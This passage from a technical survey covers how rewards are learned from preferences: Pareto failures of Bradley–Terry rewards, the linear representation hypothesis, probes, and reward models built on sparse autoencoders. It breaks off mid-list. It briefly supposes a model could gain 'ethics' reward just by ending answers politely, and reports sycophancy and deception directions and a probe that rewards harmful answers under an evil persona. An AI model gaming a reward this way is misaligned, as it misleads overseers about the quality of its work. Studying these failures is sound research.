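| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
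| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three people prefer c′ to c, but the learned reward puts c first. The copies barely affect the learned weights, which are now about (0.42, 0.09), because people disagree about the other 14 pairs and those pairs dominate the loss. (The original proof gives the majority weights of (1, 1), under which c would beat c′. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the proof contains a wrong value but that the theorem still holds.)

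The learned weights equal 0.03 times the first two people's weights minus 0.39 times the third person's. The reward therefore counts the third person's preferences negatively, including the one that everybody shares. When everyone would welcome some change, a linear reward respects all unanimous preferences only if its weights are a sum of people's weights, each multiplied by a number that is zero or greater.

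### Where the fault lies

Neither linear rewards nor the Bradley–Terry model causes this failure alone. A linear reward can rank c′ above c, as each person's own reward does. If every answer could have its own reward, independent of its features, the Bradley–Terry fit would also rank c′ above c, because the two answers have the same record against the other four and c′ wins every direct comparison with c. Ge and colleagues cite earlier proofs that Bradley–Terry rewards satisfy Pareto optimality in this classical setting.

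The failure comes from combining this way of fitting with a restricted set of rewards. When the rewards for all the answers depend on the same two weights, moving c′ above c also changes the other rewards, so the best fit makes a small error on one unanimous pair to do better on the disputed ones. Giving each answer its own reward removes this conflict, but provides no way to score an answer that nobody has compared, which a reward model has to do.

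Using majorities instead of individual votes does not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that if a rule knows only which answer the majority prefers in each pair, and must produce a linear reward, it will sometimes violate Pareto optimality. They propose a different voting rule:

1. Give each answer a Copeland score, which is the number of other answers that a majority considers worse.
2. Keep only the rankings that some list of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
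3. Among the answers that can come first in such a ranking, choose the one with the highest Copeland score. Fill the remaining places in the same way.

In the example, this rule returns the majority's ranking, which puts c′ above c. It requires every person's ranking to be linear in the shared features, because otherwise step 2 might leave nothing. Ge and colleagues present the rule as a theoretical result and don't claim using it would produce better models.

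### Principles as voters

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, apply the same model to written principles. A principle such as helpfulness is treated as a voter who prefers the more helpful of two answers. They represent each principle as a direction in a network's representation of answers, and justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. They also consider unanimity more relevant for principles than for people, because a few principles agree more often than many people do.

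They trace the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. Suppose one voter has weights (0.5, 1), and the answers are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The voter slightly prefers c to b. If the fitted weights θ must have length 1, the best fit points almost exactly along the first feature, because this separates a from the other two answers as far as possible, and so it ranks b above c. When several voters disagree, the limit need not be explicit, because a large reward difference on a disputed pair is penalised whichever answer it favours.

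Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can also fail. For degree d their example uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for quadratic rewards and 112 for degree ten. One voter cares only about feature x and another only about feature y, and the first voter's preferences count twice. Both prefer (δ, δ) to (0, 0) when δ is small and positive, but they disagree about every other pair. The remaining answers force the best polynomial to be close to −x − y, which ranks (0, 0) above (δ, δ). A higher-degree polynomial could fit these answers correctly but would fail on a larger set.

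They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, when the network's parameters have a suitable limit. They conjecture that the result also holds for deeper networks and transformers. Adding a fixed set of product features therefore can't guarantee Pareto optimality for every dataset.

Changing the data can help a linear reward satisfy Pareto optimality. Suppose the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Then a linear reward fitted with a suitable loss, including Bradley–Terry, does so for all possible answers, provided at least two voters' weights point in different directions. With such data, each voter's loss depends only on the length of the reward's weights θ and their angle to the voter's weights. If θ got a unanimous preference wrong, turning it towards the preferred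 direction would reduce its angle to every voter's weights and lower every voter's loss, so θ couldn't be the best fit.

Both conditions on the data matter. Hollender and Kraiczy show that Bradley–Terry training can still fail if the differences are spread evenly across directions but vary in length. Rescaling the differences is easy, but covering every direction evenly is much harder when answers have thousands of features. The theorem doesn't give the number of comparisons needed. Even ideal data don't guarantee that the reward agrees with the majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it always should, because a change from 49% to 51% support would then switch the reward completely from one side's weights to the other's.

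### Adding a residual for each answer

Nasipuri and colleagues, in October 2026, took the data as given and allowed each answer c to have a small correction,

r(c) = θ·x_c + ε_c.

This correction is the residual from Abbeel and Ng's formula, except that the algorithm chooses it. A linear program finds the smallest total correction that makes the reward agree with every unanimous preference and with as many majority preferences as possible. The reward can't agree with all the majority preferences when they form a cycle, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

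A new answer has no correction, so after training only θ can be used to judge it. A second version of the program therefore adds a penalty whenever θ alone fails to put the preferred answer ahead by a chosen margin. The researchers tested both versions on statements about public issues. Each test used 500 groups, each with five voters who had ranked four statements, and 768 features from a text-embedding model. The table shows the share of preferences that θ alone reversed.

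| Method | Unanimous | Other majority | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest corrections | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Corrections plus penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

Bradley–Terry training reversed only about one in 45 unanimous preferences on real data. The new method made far fewer errors of both kinds. The programs chose θ using these same comparisons, so the figures don't show how well θ would rank new statements. With 768 features, some choice of weights can put almost any set of up to 769 answers in any given order. A close fit to 2,000 statements that people compared only in groups of four is therefore weak evidence that their preferences are linear.

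## What is known about concepts as directions in large models, 2022 to 2026

Hollender and Kraiczy justify treating written principles as linear voters by citing the linear representation hypothesis. Most researchers start from the version in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, its activations. The hypothesis is that this list is a sum of directions, one for each concept present:

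h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + x_mW_m.

Here Wᵢ is the direction for concept i, and xᵢ is how strongly the concept is present in the input. The concepts can be very complicated functions of the text, because only the step from concepts to activations has to be linear. If that step is linear for the things people care about, a network might supply the features that designers otherwise have to write by hand.

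Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes the weak hypothesis that some or many of the features a network uses are directions from the strong hypothesis that all or nearly all of them are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. The difference matters a lot for reward learning because, if only the weak form holds, a concept the reward depends on may not be a direction.

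Smith's argument against the strong form is that a network can use knowledge without storing it as a separate item. A chess program probably needs to represent the board, but it doesn't need to represent the rule for how knights move, because a collection of circuits and heuristics can produce legal knight moves without a direction for the rule. Likewise, a model might reliably tell the truth without a direction for honesty. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that its title should have called the strong hypothesis wrong.

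### More concepts than dimensions

A layer with d numbers can hold at most d directions at right angles to one another, but a language model has to represent far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that represent extra features by letting their directions overlap, which the researchers call superposition. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them using a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

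Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with value 1, and we measure each feature by projecting the activations onto its direction. The projection is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1, and rescaling restores its value to 1.

This fails if features 1 and 3 occur together. Their directions add up to a vector that points exactly along feature 2, so the same procedure gives 0.45 for feature 2 and zero for the two features that are present. Superposition works because rare features seldom occur together. But a reward for answers that are both helpful and safe depends on two features occurring together.

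A network can also leave features out altogether. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that, in the same toy model, the network represents more features as the layer gets wider, until it represents them all. Elhage's networks dropped the features that mattered least to the training objective, but in a language model these may not be the features that matter least to people.

### How many concepts fit

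The number of features a layer can hold depends on how we read them. For example, two rare features can share one dimension if one raises its value and the other lowers it. A ReLU can recover both almost perfectly if they are rare enough. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that any linear reading leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

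In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation, in which activations are a sum of directions, from linear accessibility, in which a weighted sum of activations recovers each feature. Suppose there are m possible features and at most k of them are present in any one input. If we can use any method to read the features, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. If we have to use weighted sums, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and we need at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k). Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed when any method is allowed, and roughly quadruples it when only weighted sums are.

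To prove that k² log m dimensions are enough, we bound the error in reading feature i. Every other feature that is present adds an error equal to its value times the overlap between the two directions. If the values are at most 1 and every overlap is below ε/k, the total error from k features is below ε. Random directions have overlaps this small once there are about k² log m dimensions, with a constant factor that depends on ε.

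For a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width. A large model therefore has room for a direction for a given human value, as long as few concepts occur at once, but the theorem doesn't show that training produces such a direction. Shi and colleagues add that storing features takes less width than computing new ones from them, at least for the families of logical tasks that theorists have analysed.

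### Probes and the Othello model

Researchers usually look for a concept with a linear probe. They collect the activation vector h for each labelled input, fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the label, and test the result on new inputs.

The best-known test uses a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, with no description of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used probes to try to recover the contents of each square from the network's activations. Nonlinear probes succeeded and linear probes did poorly, so the network seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

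In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. The table shows the range of accuracy across the network's eight layers.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
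| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most likely content of each square gives 61.8% accuracy. A probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours at random to the rest would score 75% halfway through a game, so the linear probes may have learned almost nothing about colour.

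The reason is that whether a disc is black depends on a product, like the one between helpfulness and safety. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when m·t = 1, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. The network's representation is therefore linear in "mine" and "yours" but not in "black" and "white", although anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions. If a person's reward depended on the number of black discs, it would not be linear in the "mine" and "yours" directions, even if those directions were perfect.

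*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found nearly the same accuracies, from 90.8% to 99.5%, with the "mine" and "yours" labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features.

A probe can read information that the network doesn't use. To test for use, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the activations to flip a disc, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of wrong moves fell from 2.72 to 0.10 with this change, compared with 0.12 when the activations were edited with a nonlinear probe. The directions don't explain everything the network does, because late in the game it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the board became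 readable.

### The causal form

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, connect reading a concept with changing it. They start from pairs that differ in only one concept, such as king and queen or man and woman. Their version of the hypothesis has three parts:

- *Subspace*: the differences within all such pairs point in the same direction.
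- *Measurement*: a linear probe can read the concept.
- *Intervention*: adding a steering vector changes the concept and leaves others alone.

At a language model's last layer, these parts are closely related. The model turns the text so far into a vector λ, and each possible next word y has a vector γ(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so

log(P(queen)/P(king)) = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

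If all male–female pairs differ along one direction g, the right side is a positive multiple of λ·g, so a weighted sum of λ's entries measures the concept. Adding a vector v to λ raises the odds of "queen" if v·g is positive. Adding v does not change the odds of "King" over "king" if v is at right angles to the direction for capital letters.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including gender, translation and verb forms. For 26 of them, the differences within word pairs aligned much better than differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Before steering, the model's most likely continuation of "Long live the" was "king". As the researchers added more of the gender vector, "queen" moved to first place and "king" dropped out of the top five. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*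 extends the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal, and estimates directions for more than 900 of them.

The angles between concepts are harder to interpret, because we can stretch the space of λ and shrink the word vectors to compensate, which changes the angles but none of the model's predictions. Park and colleagues therefore defined a measure of angle under which concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles. Most of their concepts were nearly at right angles by this measure. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the steering results are better evidence than the angles.

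### Truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy

Gender and capital letters are far from the concepts a reward would need to represent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies of concepts that are closer. One study reports linear representations of truthfulness and honesty in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Another covers refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness, hallucination, persuasion and pessimism in Qwen 2.5 7B and LLaMA-2 13B. The second study's probes and steering vectors worked best at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model.

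A researcher who commented on Smith's essay had tested steering vectors for a large number of concepts and found that many did not steer well. The commenter took this as evidence that those concepts aren't linear, and as weaker evidence that the strong hypothesis is false, but said this conclusion was not rigorous.

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compared directions in Llama models with people's judgments of words. A survey of 1,750 Americans had collected ratings of 360 words on scales such as good–bad and soft–hard. For each of 32 scales, the researchers took ten pairs of opposites, such as "great" and "terrible", and averaged the differences between the two words' activations to get a direction. They then projected the 360 words onto it. The projections correlated with people's ratings on every scale, but the correlations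 ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8, which means they accounted for between about 9% and more than 64% of the variation in the ratings.

The 32 directions also overlapped. Their three most important components accounted for more than 45% of their total variation in the small model and more than 33% in the large one. If the directions were at right angles and equally long, any three would account for about 9%. When Kozlowski and Boutyline steered a word along one scale, its ratings on other scales moved too, in proportion to the overlap. For example, steering "piano" towards "beautiful" would also make the model more likely to call it soft. The overlaps match the associations in the survey, so they aren't errors, but an engineer who adjusts one value-laden direction will probably change others too.

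### Circles, spirals and concentric layers

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, moving the activations along the circle changed the answers to questions like what day comes three days after Monday, so these two models use the circle to answer them.

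A probe can still pick out one day. In the direction of Monday, Monday scores 1, its neighbours score 0.62 and the other days score less, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. The circle's two coordinates are enough to tell all seven days apart, but a reward that is linear in them can't represent a preference for Tuesdays and Fridays over the other five days. This is because the days are the corners of a regular heptagon, and the two highest corners in any direction are always neighbours.

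Chris Olah responded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceding that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had mixed up two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. He considers the second claim much deeper. He calls a representation linear if features combine by addition and become more intense by scaling, and a circle can meet both conditions. The circle would be one two-dimensional feature, rather than a set of separate directions, if the representation were continuous, for example if a model put midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

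*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that models represent the days of the week as a ring. It uses 6,720 prompts that give two days different likelihoods, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The distinction affects how to interpret a probe's reading. If a model averages the vectors for Monday and Wednesday when it is unsure between them, the result points towards Tuesday, at 62% of the circle's radius. A probe would then give a weak reading for Tuesday, even though the prompt didn't mention it.

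Lee and colleagues list other shapes. Several models arrange numbers in a spiral when adding two-digit numbers, and LLaMA-3 70B arranges the elements of the periodic table in a similar way. Some recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, store an item's position in the size of its vector, so different positions form concentric layers. These networks are a counterexample even to Olah's version, because scaling the vector changes the position it represents.

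How often a fact appears in training may also affect whether a model represents it linearly. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations of relations whose members often appear together in text, such as a country and its capital, but not of rarer relations, such as a company and its chief executive.

### Searching without labels

A probe finds only concepts that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels:

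1. Collect activations h from a large amount of text.
2. Compute a much longer list z = ReLU(Ah + b), where A is a table of weights and b a list of constants.
3. Rebuild the activations as ĥ = Dz + c. Each column of D is a direction, and the entries of z set how much of each to add.
4. Adjust A, b, D and c to make ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ small, keeping the columns of D at a fixed length. The second term pushes most entries of z to zero.
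5. Read the texts with the largest zᵢ to guess what direction i represents, and add that direction to the activations to see what changes.

In Claude 3 Sonnet, this method found directions for sycophancy, deception and the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening the bridge direction made the model keep mentioning the bridge.

Researchers disagree about whether these directions are the network's own features. Smith gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes as six directions. An autoencoder that is too large could instead learn nine, one for each coloured shape. A reward that is linear in the six directions can only add points for colour to points for shape, while a reward that is linear in the nine can give each combination any value. Whether a reward is linear in a model's features can therefore depend on the size of the autoencoder.

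A convincing description of a direction is also only weak evidence that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values during training scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

The lists are also far from complete. Anthropic extracted 13 million features from one model, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. Olah notes that Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections, perhaps a hundred such things per neighbourhood. This suggests there are at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion, and the rarest may be practically impossible to find. A feature that is rare in text can still matter to a reward. Collisions, for example, were rare in the driving demonstrations because they mattered so much.

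Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, later concluded that they are useful for exploring a model but don't reveal its true variables.

### What a testable claim has to specify

Lee and colleagues found 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify linear methods. But the strong form, that all features are represented linearly, has counterexamples. The weak form, that some features are, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of those features.

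One proposal is that every claim of linear representation should name a model M, a layer l, a feature f and a set of inputs D. The feature is linearly represented if some weighted sum of the activations at layer l predicts f on D with an average error below a stated tolerance. Researchers have to test separately whether the model uses that representation, by changing the activations and observing the output.

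Each of the four items can change the answer. In Othello, the answer depended on the feature. For GloVe, an older set of word vectors, it depended on the inputs. GloVe's accuracy on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" was 75% on one test and below 30% on a larger one. Studies can also use the same name for different features. Park and colleagues studied gender as the difference between "king" and "queen", while the work on Claude 3 Sonnet studied gender bias in sentences about nurses.

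The main theorems, including Park's, use the formula that turns the last layer into word probabilities, so they don't apply to earlier layers. Yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear representations in the middle of the network, and several of the nonlinear ones at the end. Lee and colleagues consider the reason an open problem. Results about the last layer therefore can't justify a probe for sycophancy at layer 15, which needs its own tests.

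*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the word "direction" refers to different mathematical objects, so the hypothesis is several related claims. A direction can be a displacement added to activations, a set of weights used to read them, a term in a sum of features, or part of a larger subspace.

Confusing the direction that represents a concept with the weights that read it can do harm. Suppose a network represents politeness as (1, 0) and truthfulness as (1, 1). The weights that read politeness without picking up truthfulness are (1, −1), and the weights that read truthfulness without picking up politeness are (0, 1). If an engineer tries to make the model more polite by adding the politeness probe (1, −1) to the activations, the politeness reading rises by 2 and the truthfulness reading falls by 1. Adding (1, 0) instead would raise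 only the politeness reading.

Yao and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in Arditi and others' well-known study of refusal. The study computes one vector from differences in average activations, then either adds it to the activations or removes their component along it. Removal depends only on the line the vector lies along, while addition also depends on the vector's length. For activations (3, 4) and a vector (2, 0), adding gives (5, 4) and removing gives (0, 4). Doubling the vector changes the first result to (7, 4) but leaves the second unchanged. Both interventions worked, but adding supports a claim about a shift of a particular size, while removing supports a claim about a line through the space.

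## Whether linear representations rescue the older methods, 2023 to 2026

If a large model already represents the concepts people care about as readable directions in its activations, nobody has to write the features by hand. An engineer could freeze a language model, fit a linear probe for each concept, and use the probes' outputs as the features φ in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm or in Zhu and colleagues' theory of learning from comparisons, which would leave only the reward weights unknown.

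Using concept readings as features instead of raw activations could save a lot of data. In Zhu and colleagues' bound, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, so replacing 4,096 raw activations with 20 concept readings would cut the comparisons needed by a factor of about 200.

A long list of concepts need not require a very large number of demonstrations, so an engineer who is unsure which concepts matter could include them all. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the error in the return can't exceed the largest error in any one feature's average. About 50 ln(2k/δ) demonstrations are then enough to estimate the averages of k features, where δ is the chance of failure. For δ = 0.05, that is 392 demonstrations for 64 features and 739 for a sparse autoencoder with 65,536. With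 the same permitted loss, Abbeel and Ng's own formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations for 64 features and would give 194 million for the autoencoder.

### What would have to be true

For the old guarantees to cover a reward built from such readings, six things have to hold:

- *Present*: the model represents every concept in question.
- *Readable*: a weighted sum of activations gives each concept's value accurately.
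- *Correctly identified*: each reading measures the concept the engineer has in mind, and not something correlated with it.
- *Complete*: the true reward depends on nothing else.
- *Combined linearly*: the true reward is a weighted sum of the concepts.
- *Stable*: the readings stay accurate while training pushes a system to raise them.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, concepts are present and readable in a network's activations, but the reward need not combine them linearly. For example, a reward equal to helpfulness times safety is not a weighted sum of the two, even if both are perfectly readable. If the network also stores their product, this reward is linear in the activations but still nonlinear in helpfulness and safety.

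Abbeel and Ng's proof doesn't depend on what the features mean, so it applies even if the reward is linear only in activations. But a designer who wants to read the weights, fix their signs or look for omissions needs a reward that is linear in concepts. Most experiments fit a readout to activations, so they test only linearity in activations.

### Reward models built on sparse autoencoders

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) made the reward a weighted sum of sparse features. They trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, discarded the layers above, and computed the score as Σ wᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i. They then froze the autoencoder and trained the weights wᵢ and the layers below the autoencoder on about 80,000 preference pairs. Their best model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test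 of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a larger conventional model. When they replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4.

A weighted sum of sparse features can therefore predict preferences well. But training changed the layers that compute the activations, and those layers could have learned to compute products of concepts, which would then appear as single features. So the result doesn't show that preferences are linear in the original model's concepts.

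The engineers also didn't know the features in advance. GPT-4o labeled them after training, based on texts in which each feature was active. It linked one feature with a positive weight to ethical considerations. That feature is active on advice about never asking for sensitive information by email, but also on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A system trained on this reward might earn part of the reward attributed to ethics by ending its answers politely. *SAFER* (2025) tests such labels in practice by using a reward model's safety-related features to choose which preference data to corrupt or clean.

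In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) left the language model unchanged, which gives a cleaner test of what the model already represents. They picked 256 directions from an existing autoencoder, half of them active more often in preferred answers and half in rejected ones. They projected each answer's activations onto these directions and trained a small nonlinear network to turn the projections into a score. The table shows the network's accuracy on three sets of comparisons with different inputs from Gemma-2-9B.

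| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| The autoencoder's feature strengths | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| All activations | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Using random directions instead of the chosen ones lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.9 points. Information about preferences is evidently spread widely through the activations, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the chosen directions represent the right concepts. The feature strengths, the numbers researchers usually interpret, did about as well as random directions.

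The full activations had a slight advantage on familiar data but lost it on new data. Liu and colleagues used each reward model to filter pairs of answers that a language model had generated, then trained the language model on the remaining pairs. The trained model scored 79.9, 60.4 and 65.2 on the three tasks when the filter used the chosen directions, and 78.7, 59.5 and 64.9 when it used the full activations. These differences are small, but they suggest that a few selected directions transfer better. Both reward models used a nonlinear network to compute the reward, so the comparison doesn't show that a weighted sum would have been enough.

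### What named features miss in people's preferences

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues directly tested how much of people's choices a weighted sum of named features can explain. For each of seven datasets of comparisons between two answers, they trained an autoencoder on the difference between the answers' text embeddings, which are lists of numbers summarising a text's meaning. Each autoencoder had 32 features, with about four active for any pair. A logistic regression then predicted from these features which answer people chose.

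They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a prediction ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model. They calculated that the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of what the full embeddings captured. The full embeddings therefore captured about 80% of the reward model's improvement, so more of that improvement is lost before the autoencoder than in it.

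Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because the embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. The list of features would therefore lack the most important one for those questions.

Some of the fitted weights also reflect interactions between the question and the answer. In one dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. The effect of mentioning it depends on the question, but the features describe only the answers. A reward with this fixed negative weight would therefore also penalise a good answer to someone who did ask about sustainability.

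Weights also differ between groups of people. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. A single reward for both would need a feature that records the setting. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) instead divides the reward model into parts that are active in different domains. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) finds a small set of preferences that works across topics, which supports the optimistic view, although people could share that set and still weight its members differently.

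Even an incomplete list of features can help repair a reward. In data from LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, and users often voted for the unsafe alternative. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data got 46.2% of safety comparisons right, up from 8.9%, with no measurable loss in its other abilities. Guessing would get 25%. The reward model was an ordinary neural network, so using named features this way doesn't require the reward to be linear in them.

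### Whose values a probe reads

Finding one direction for how good something is would avoid the need for a list of concepts. *Utility Engineering* (2025) comes close to this with models' own preferences. The researchers asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500 descriptions, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Linear probes on the models' activations predicted these utilities, and in larger models the probes' predictions explained the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

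But these are the model's values. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, which few people would want a reward to copy. The utilities were also nonlinear in quantity, and the curve a ln N + b often fitted the utility of N units of a good very well. With a = 1, going from 1 unit to 10 adds 2.30 to the utility, and going from 10 to 20 adds 0.69. So a probe that is linear in activations can be used to predict a utility that is far from linear in the number of lives.

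Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained probes on choices between tasks. On new tasks, the probes' readings correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 for Qwen-3.5-122B. When a whole topic was absent from training, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872. If readings and utilities are jointly normal, the new-task correlations imply that the task with the highest reading out of 100 would have a utility averaging 2.17 standard deviations above the mean for Gemma and 2.37 for Qwen, compared with 2.51 for a perfect reading.

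However, the probe's reading depends on the role the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues compared 500 harmful answers with benign answers on the same topics. The harmful answers scored 4.52 lower on average when Gemma was in its normal role as an assistant, but 1.15 higher when it was prompted to play an evil character. The probe worked as a measure of the current character's preferences but failed as a measure of goodness, because it would give harmful answers the higher reward as soon as the model took on the evil character. A similar probe on a separate text-embedding model still scored the harmful answers lower, although its scores for true and false statements did flip when the prompt demanded lies. The assistant's probe was essentially useless on a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be sadistic.

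The direction also isn't unique, since several directions at right angles to one another tracked the same preferences. Leaving out one of the five sources of tasks rotated the fitted direction by as much as 45 degrees, but the fitted utilities still had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the originals. A test like Brown and colleagues', which requires a robot to supply its weights, can't tolerate this variation, but feature matching can because it doesn't need the right weights.

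### Linear and nonlinear readouts in a robot model

Physical quantities are easier to test than values, because a simulator supplies the correct answer. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its task was to put two mugs on two plates. The researchers ran 32 short sequences of movements from each of 404 situations and recorded where the mugs ended up.

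They first tried to predict how far each mug would move. One readout added a weighted sum of the activations to a weighted sum of numbers describing the gripper's movements. The other used products of the two, so that the weights on the activations depended on the movements. In held-out episodes, the additive readout accounted for 80% to 95% of the variance in how far the mugs moved, and the product readout for 90% to 98%. More flexible nonlinear readouts added at most 3 percentage points, so a linear readout loses little once it has the right products. The additive readout does worse because a movement lifts a mug only if the gripper is holding it.

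Judging an action requires more than reading the current state. A probe without the movement terms accounted for 64% and 62% of the variance in the two mugs' later heights, and adding those terms raised this to 95% and 96%. Some basic facts about the current state were also hard to read, such as one horizontal coordinate of the second mug, where the probe accounted for only 58% of the variance.

Jeong and colleagues also prove that, under technical conditions, for any finite list of physical quantities there is a representation that supports linear readouts of this kind to any desired accuracy. They do not show that training produces such a representation. The theorem also covers only quantities that are functions of the physical state, and someone has to list them.

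Being able to read a quantity from the model's activations didn't give control over it. Shifting the activations along the direction used to read the quantity's current value often moved it the wrong way. Shifting them along a direction that accounted for how the model turns activations into movements raised the quantity steadily in 138 of 140 situations.

### Training on the readings

The least invasive way to use a probe as a reward is to choose among a model's answers without changing the model. *Q-Probe* (2024) does this with a probe that predicts the expected reward. *ThoughtProbe* (Wang and Xu, 2025) fits a logistic regression to separate correct step-by-step reasoning from answers without any steps, and uses its score to decide which lines of reasoning to continue. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, to 38.2%, against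 33.8% for the best alternative tested. The paper cites a proof that such a score ranks answers in the same order as a Bradley–Terry reward. A correct ranking is enough for picking one answer, but not for reinforcement learning, which maximises the average reward.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, went further and trained a model on probe readings. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, and their aim was to reduce false statements in long answers by Gemma-3-12B. The method has four steps:

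1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each is false.
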